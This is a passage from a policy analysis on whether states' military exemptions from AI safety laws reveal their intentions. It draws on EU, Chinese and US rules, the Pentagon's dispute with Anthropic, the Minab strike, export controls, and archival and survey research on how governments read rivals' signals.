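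Procurement standards are mostly about quality. NATO's AQAP 2110, which buyers write into defence contracts, requires a supplier to manage design and production so that the product meets its specification. A company could satisfy it by building a dangerous model exactly as a ministry had specified. Some supporters of the separate-rules reading say that such standards already bind European defence firms. They are right about reliability, but the standards offer little protection against catastrophe.

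The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, has a more specific rule. Its 2021 regulation denies money to lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to attack people. The EU was thus able to set a safety condition for defence contractors it was paying, three years before it exempted their military systems from the AI Act. France led the campaign for that exemption, but its defence minister, Florence Parly, had promised in 2019 that France would not let a fully autonomous machine decide who lives or dies. The regulation and Parly's promise address who decides to kill, and do not cover a model that helps design a pathogen.

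### China's position papers and military rules

China has published more about how states in general should use military AI than about what its own forces must do. In a position paper submitted to a United Nations arms-control meeting in December 2021, it called on major powers to develop the technology prudently, keep weapons under human control and make sure people can suspend them at any time.

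A Chinese working paper from 2022 comes closer to the idea of a system that escapes control. It describes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal systems that operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once they have started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all five features to count as unacceptable, and no army would want a weapon with all of them. China could therefore support a ban on these terms without giving up anything it was likely to build.

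In 2022, China's Central Military Commission announced regulations on testing military equipment for reliability under realistic combat conditions. If it has also told laboratories to check models for dangerous knowledge or attempts to escape, it has not said so publicly. The published record therefore supports the separate-rules reading less well for China than for the United States in 2024, although China also publishes fewer of its military rules overall.

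### Nuclear weapons and the military-AI summits

The United States and China share one relevant commitment. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not previously made such a commitment with the United States. The commitment covers each state's own most destructive weapons, so fear of commercial harms cannot explain it.

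The statement is weak as a costly signal. Neither leader wanted to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, the statement is not a treaty, and nobody can check compliance. It also covers only the final decision. AI could still analyse warnings of an attack or recommend targets, and a president with ten minutes to respond might have little choice but to trust it.

International summits on military AI have produced slightly stronger texts but lost support from the most important powers. The first, in The Hague in 2023, issued a short call for responsible use that both the United States and China endorsed. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that supports human control of nuclear weapons and calls for preventing AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to terrorists. About sixty countries endorsed it, including the United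 States but not China. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

The Seoul text is the only summit document that clearly addresses mass-casualty capability, though it did not require the governments that endorsed it to test any models. It combines a limit on their own nuclear decisions with a call to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, so it fits both the separate-rules and the wrong-hands readings.

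### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The wrong-hands reading predicts that a government will resist limits on itself, and the Pentagon's treatment of the AI company Anthropic fits this closely.

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, issued a strategy for "Military AI Dominance". Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". The strategy also gave a new account of "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and its main objection there was to models with ideological "tuning".

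Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on condition that the Pentagon not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to TNW, which published emails from the negotiations, chief executive Dario Amodei refused the phrase "all lawful uses" because American law permits domestic surveillance. The Pentagon rejected both limits on 27 February and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies.

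The designation had two legal bases. In August, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one version as retaliation, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

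Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the rejection of Anthropic's limits a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons. The rejection alone does not justify that conclusion. Directive 3000.09 still applied, so the Pentagon already had rules on autonomous weapons. It could reasonably object to a company adding others, because elected officials, unlike Anthropic, answer to voters for how the military fights.

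But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, as the president told it to do three months later, whereas it needs Anthropic's agreement to change a contract. A department that feared its own future misuse of AI might have welcomed a restriction it could not remove on its own. The Pentagon instead treated Anthropic's power over the model as the danger.

We can learn much less from the dispute about catastrophic capabilities, because neither of Anthropic's two limits concerned biological weapons or models that escape control. We don't know how the Pentagon would have responded to a contract that required tests for those dangers but left it free to choose its targets.

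### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff identify targets. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

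It is hard to assess whether a military used "appropriate levels of human judgment" without knowing how many people checked the system's suggestions and what they were able to see. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but a hundred teams working in parallel would have had almost two and a half hours for each, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war.

One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. AI's role is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had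 not released its findings by late November.

If staff relied on an old record that showed a military building, the same mistake could have happened without AI. If Maven ranked the school as a target and nobody had time to question the ranking, the system made a kind of error that predates AI more likely. Neither case involves a model escaping its operators, so Minab is evidence about reliability and oversight, and only indirect evidence about how seriously the Pentagon takes loss of control.

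The strike is better evidence about whether the separate rules work. The October 2024 framework was still formally in force at the time, including its ban on using AI to identify whether civilians are present without rigorous testing and trained oversight. Directive 3000.09's senior review probably did not apply, because a system that suggests targets to people is not an autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon finds that staff used Maven to check for civilians, the next question will be whether anyone had tested it for that task. A rule that soldiers do not follow in wartime gives other countries little reassurance, even if the officials who wrote it understood the danger well.

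### Export controls

The wrong-hands reading also predicts export controls, and the United States has imposed them on China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, arguing that China could use them to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, make military decisions faster and abuse human rights. The newest restriction took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

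The United States also tried to control models directly. A January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable models unless their developers had already published them. Officials were worried that the models could help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. That May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The June 2026 memorandum relies on partnerships with AI companies instead. According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

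Export controls are stronger evidence of a government's intentions than speeches because they cost domestic companies money. When the US government tightened the rules in April 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly because of chips it had made for China. A government that cared only about commerce would have wanted those sales, so the commercial-harm reading can't easily explain the controls unless their real aim was to protect American companies from Chinese competition.

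One piece of evidence for that alternative is Trump's agreement in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. A government that believed the chips could help cause a catastrophe probably would not have accepted a share of the revenue in return for allowing the sales. More likely, the administration wants to preserve a military advantage but is willing to give up a little of it. The export controls also suggest that Washington mostly fears China's army getting better weapons and making faster decisions. It could fear both and still have complete confidence in its own AI.

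### Chinese military procurement

China's army is also adopting commercial AI quickly, and its purchasing notices are more direct evidence of this than its diplomatic papers. CSET, the Georgetown centre, examined 2,857 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024. The suppliers included younger private companies and civilian universities as well as state-owned arms makers. Reuters found in 2025 that about a dozen army tenders that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese laboratory. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had already presented a military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model.

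China regulates what DeepSeek's chatbot may tell the public, while its army buys systems that use the same company's models. This resembles American conduct. However, procurement notices are poor evidence of the restrictions that apply after delivery. A public tender normally describes the equipment a unit wants, and an army would put sensitive safety requirements in a classified contract. The notices also leave out secret projects, where the most capable systems are likely to be.

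In an earlier study of 64 Chinese journal articles, CSET found defence specialists worrying that AI systems would be unreliable, that officers could not trust them and that the systems might cause a crisis to escalate. Escalation could end in mass death, but this fear is about how AI might affect a confrontation with the United States, not about the system itself escaping control.

### Secrecy and haste

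Some American safeguards may be classified, since both the 2024 and 2026 memoranda provide for a classified annex. Suppose an observer thinks it 40% likely that the administration fears having catastrophic capabilities itself, and then sees it drop the public safeguards on biological work and self-spreading code. If a government with that fear would drop them 30% of the time and one without it 60% of the time, the observer's estimate falls to 25%. But a government with that fear might have moved the safeguards into the annex. If that possibility raises its chance of dropping the public version to 50%, the estimate falls only to 36%.

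The 2024 memorandum makes this explanation less persuasive. It had both a classified annex and a detailed public framework, so the government could evidently publish such safeguards without revealing secrets. An administration that wanted to reassure other countries would have had a reason to keep the safeguards public.

Haste is also ambiguous. Hegseth has told the Pentagon's AI office to measure how quickly it deploys systems. He also promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. On 30 September he announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Oliverio (2026) linked the command to a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology, in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Two months later, an internal memo set the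 command's first deadlines, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The Pentagon may still be afraid of AI. The January strategy calls the military's adoption of AI "a race", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, and a state can race because it is afraid of coming second. In the simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that thinks losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win is good would prefer that both sides pause. If it expects its rival to race anyway, it would race too, even though it thinks the race is bad on balance, because racing is worth −0.025 to it and pausing is worth −0.45.

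What the Pentagon gives up for speed therefore reveals more about its intentions than the speed itself. Even a state that feels forced to race benefits from knowing whether its own systems will do what their operators intend. Yet Liang notes that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting funding by two-thirds for the office that independently tests major weapons. The armed services run their own tests, so the cut would not leave new systems untested, but the services are less independent because they also want the weapons. Fear of China can explain why the Pentagon would shorten its purchasing process much better than it can explain why the Pentagon would weaken the office best placed to report that a weapon doesn't work as intended.

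## Archives and experiments on how states' intentions are read

An exemption can change a rival's policy only if someone in its government notices it and treats it as evidence of intentions. Political scientists have used archives and survey experiments to find out what people rely on to judge another state's intentions. None of the studies below is about an AI law, so applying them to exemptions involves some guesswork.

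### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Yarhi-Milo studied more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, to learn how governments judged an adversary's long-term plans. Her three cases are the Carter administration and the second Reagan administration judging the Soviet Union, and Britain judging Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939. She checked whether officials changed their opinions when the adversary's forces grew or when it did something costly, such as invading a country, and what reasons they gave.

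Intelligence services judged other states' intentions mostly by counting weapons. In the late 1970s, American analysts predicted a more aggressive Soviet foreign policy because the military balance was moving in Moscow's favour. Political leaders gave such counts much less attention. In February 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but did not mention Soviet military capabilities.

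Leaders often disagreed about what the same act meant. Carter said the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his presidency. He also felt betrayed, because he had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that June and believed they understood each other. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the invasion an "aberration" and thought the motive was mainly defensive.

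Face-to-face meetings strongly influenced leaders' judgments, for better and worse. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, thought him "a man who could be relied upon". Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over four summits. He was also impressed when people he had privately named to Gorbachev began to receive permits to leave the Soviet Union, although this was a small concession for Moscow. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never changed his mind about Soviet aims, even after Moscow accepted an unequal cut in missiles and began to leave Afghanistan. The intelligence agencies did not revise their estimates until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan did.

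If officials judge AI in the same way, foreign analysts will count chips, data centres and military contracts, and pay little attention to the wording of Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act. Leaders may not notice it at all. Yarhi-Milo expects them to neglect abstract evidence, such as military manuals, in favour of vivid events and personal impressions. The strike on the school in Minab is much easier to remember than a clause about a law's scope.

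But leaders have sometimes drawn conclusions from a rival's domestic affairs. In 1988 Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and an independent judiciary, which helped persuade Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, that Soviet foreign policy had changed too. Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the British Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934, partly from German speeches, broadcasts and teaching, that Hitler meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. Competitive elections were a radical change for the Soviet Union, and Nazi propaganda was also out of the ordinary. Foreign readers have much less to notice when a state exempts its army from a civilian law, because such exemptions are routine.

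All of Yarhi-Milo's observers worked for Western democracies, because the records available from other states are too thin. Chinese leaders might read American laws differently. She also does not examine whether her observers judged their adversaries correctly. In the British case, the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the military chiefs had less reason to write about anything except weapons.

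### Quek's experiments on threats

In December 2017, Quek tested whether sunk, tied-hands, installment and reducible costs make a threat more believable. His participants were 1,707 American adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at random to 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

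| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High-cost threats were clearly more believable than free ones, except with installment costs, where the difference could be chance. A low cost helped only when it was reducible, meaning that carrying out the threat would recover the money. With the other three kinds of cost, low-cost threats scored slightly worse than free ones, though these differences could also be chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve.

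The first column shows a weakness in the experiments. X bears no cost in any of the four versions, so the ratings should be similar, but they range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in every row except the last. The wording evidently affected the ratings a great deal, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

A law that burdens companies but spares the army resembles a low-cost signal. If Quek's results apply here, foreigners might find such a law no more credible than a speech. But he tested threats, and a threat to fight may work differently from a promise of restraint. His hypothetical countries also had no names or histories, and his participants were ordinary Americans. He cites one earlier study in which elites responded to costly signals much as the public did, which makes the reliance on ordinary participants somewhat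 less of a problem.

### Prior beliefs and reassurance

Models of costly signals usually treat a signal's cost as independent of what the recipient thinks of it. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) challenge this assumption, drawing on research on how people accept information that fits their beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their views, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. The agreement was a bitterly partisan subject in the United States, and people might be more open-minded about a less familiar issue.

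Invented figures illustrate how this could happen with an AI law. A trusting official thinks it 70% likely that a rival government fears catastrophic capability in any hands, including its own army's, while a hawkish colleague thinks it 10% likely. The rival then passes a law that covers its army. If both officials gave the law a likelihood ratio of 5, as in the earlier worked example, their estimates would rise to 92% and 36%. But if the hawk dismissed the law as a show and gave it a ratio of only 1.2, his estimate would rise to just 12%, and the gap between the two officials would widen from 60 percentage points to 80.

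An exemption would probably change neither official's mind much. The trusting official would consider it routine. The hawk might call it damning, but he already expects the worst. Even if he thought that only 30% of fearful governments would exempt their armies, compared with 98% of other governments, his estimate of the chance that this government is fearful would only fall from 10% to 3%.

The exemption could matter more as an argument for persuading an undecided leader. Carter wavered between Brzezinski and Vance for much of 1978 and 1979, then adopted Brzezinski's reasoning after the invasion of Afghanistan. If an undecided leader's estimate started at 40%, accepting the hawk's view of the exemption would lower it to 17%.

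### Power and a record of restraint

A threat works only if its target also believes it will be left alone if it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes threats more credible but assurances less so, and that a strong state therefore needs a reputation for restraint. They tested this in a nationally representative survey experiment, published in 2021, about a hypothetical confrontation between the United States and China. They varied China's relative power and whether it had shown restraint before. Respondents judged, among other things, whether China would keep contesting the American military presence after the United States had accepted China's demand.

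Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when both its threats and its assurances were credible. Cebul and colleagues found that greater Chinese power made its assurances less credible, while a record of restraint made them more credible. The relative size of these effects is less certain. In one version of the analysis, power lowered credibility by 0.18 on their scale and restraint raised it by 0.34, but in another the two effects were nearly equal, at 0.28 and 0.29.

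Libya shows why a record matters. Before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi sought and received assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. Eight years later, the United States joined a military intervention against his government. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) examines Libya, South Africa, Iraq and Iran, and finds that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time. Pauly attributes many failures to targets who expect punishment even if they comply.

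If these findings apply to AI, the state with the most powerful military systems will find it hardest to reassure others and will have the most to gain from a record of restraint. Patell and Guest expect such a record to help because rivals may be more willing to believe a state that has kept its word, and because that state has a reputation to lose.

An AI law that exempts the military adds nothing to a state's record of restraint, because the military gives nothing up. It also breaks no promise, so it should damage the state's reputation less than withdrawing an existing safeguard would. On this reasoning, the American decision in June 2026 to rescind the published framework for military AI was probably worse for the country's reputation than any exemption in a state law. However, Cebul and colleagues studied restraint after a rival gives in to a demand, and people may judge restraint in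 developing a technology differently.

### How foreign observers have read American AI

Some evidence concerns AI itself. Xiao's finding about Google DeepMind, which Patell and Guest quote, was about AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human. If Chinese military researchers saw American state power even in a program for a board game, that view could affect how they read an exemption. A reader who thinks American companies are part of the state may see a law that binds those companies as a real limit on American power, even if it exempts the Pentagon. Or the reader may conclude that the state has kept the most dangerous uses for itself. The quoted finding is about technical achievements, so it does not show that the researchers paid attention to statutes.

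A Chinese defence newspaper's analysis of President Trump's June 2026 order is a closer test. The article expressed suspicion of American motives but overlooked the lack of tests for the Pentagon's own models. One article proves little about Chinese officials, but it shows that even a suspicious reader may not notice an exemption.

Foreign governments do notice exemptions in agreements that affect them directly. China and Russia have criticised Australia's plan to use the gap in nuclear safeguards for submarine fuel. Like Australia, they are parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they can object at the IAEA. A rival state has no comparable standing to complain about the scope of California's law.

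That could change if a government campaigned abroad for AI safety while exempting its own forces. CSET warns that American messages about democratic values in AI could expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy, and that states can send signals unintentionally. A rival could easily use the exemption to discredit such a campaign, whether or not it believed the exemption revealed anything.

### What the evidence supports and what a rival may conclude

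People who are suspicious of another state's exemption are likely to forget how common exemptions are. One way to catch this mistake is to apply the same inference to one's own country. A Chinese official who took the EU's exemption as proof that Europeans did not fear catastrophe would have to conclude the same about the Chinese government, whose rules on generative AI do not cover its army's internal systems. An American who drew that conclusion about China would face the same problem with the three state laws.

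Observers may also exaggerate how much a foreign decision has to do with them. Yarhi-Milo cites research suggesting that Carter did this when he interpreted the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A Chinese or Russian analyst could similarly assume that European governments exempted their armies in order to compete with China or Russia. The drafting records suggest that French surveillance powers and a dispute over telecommunications data mattered more.

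Analysts can also reason in circles. Yarhi-Milo found that American intelligence reports used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to judge Soviet intentions. Similarly, an analyst could assume that an exemption hides a reckless military programme, then cite that assumed programme as evidence that the exemption was sinister.

Such mistakes can affect policy even when the evidence is weak. In the simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that thinks losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win is good will pause only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will pause too. If the rival will pause when it fears the technology and race when it does not, a state that is 83% sure of the rival's fear will pause. Learning that the rival has exempted its army lowers that confidence to 82% under the worked example's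 likelihood ratio of 0.92, so the state still pauses. But if the state believes that only 30% of fearful governments would exempt their armies, its confidence falls to 60% and it races.

A state that was only 40% sure would have raced anyway. In this model, then, misreading an exemption does the most damage between states that almost trust each other. CSET recommends talks and tabletop exercises in which rivals can explain what their signals mean. A government could use them to explain why its law exempts the army and what rules apply instead. Weinberger's reaction to Gorbachev suggests some listeners would remain unconvinced.
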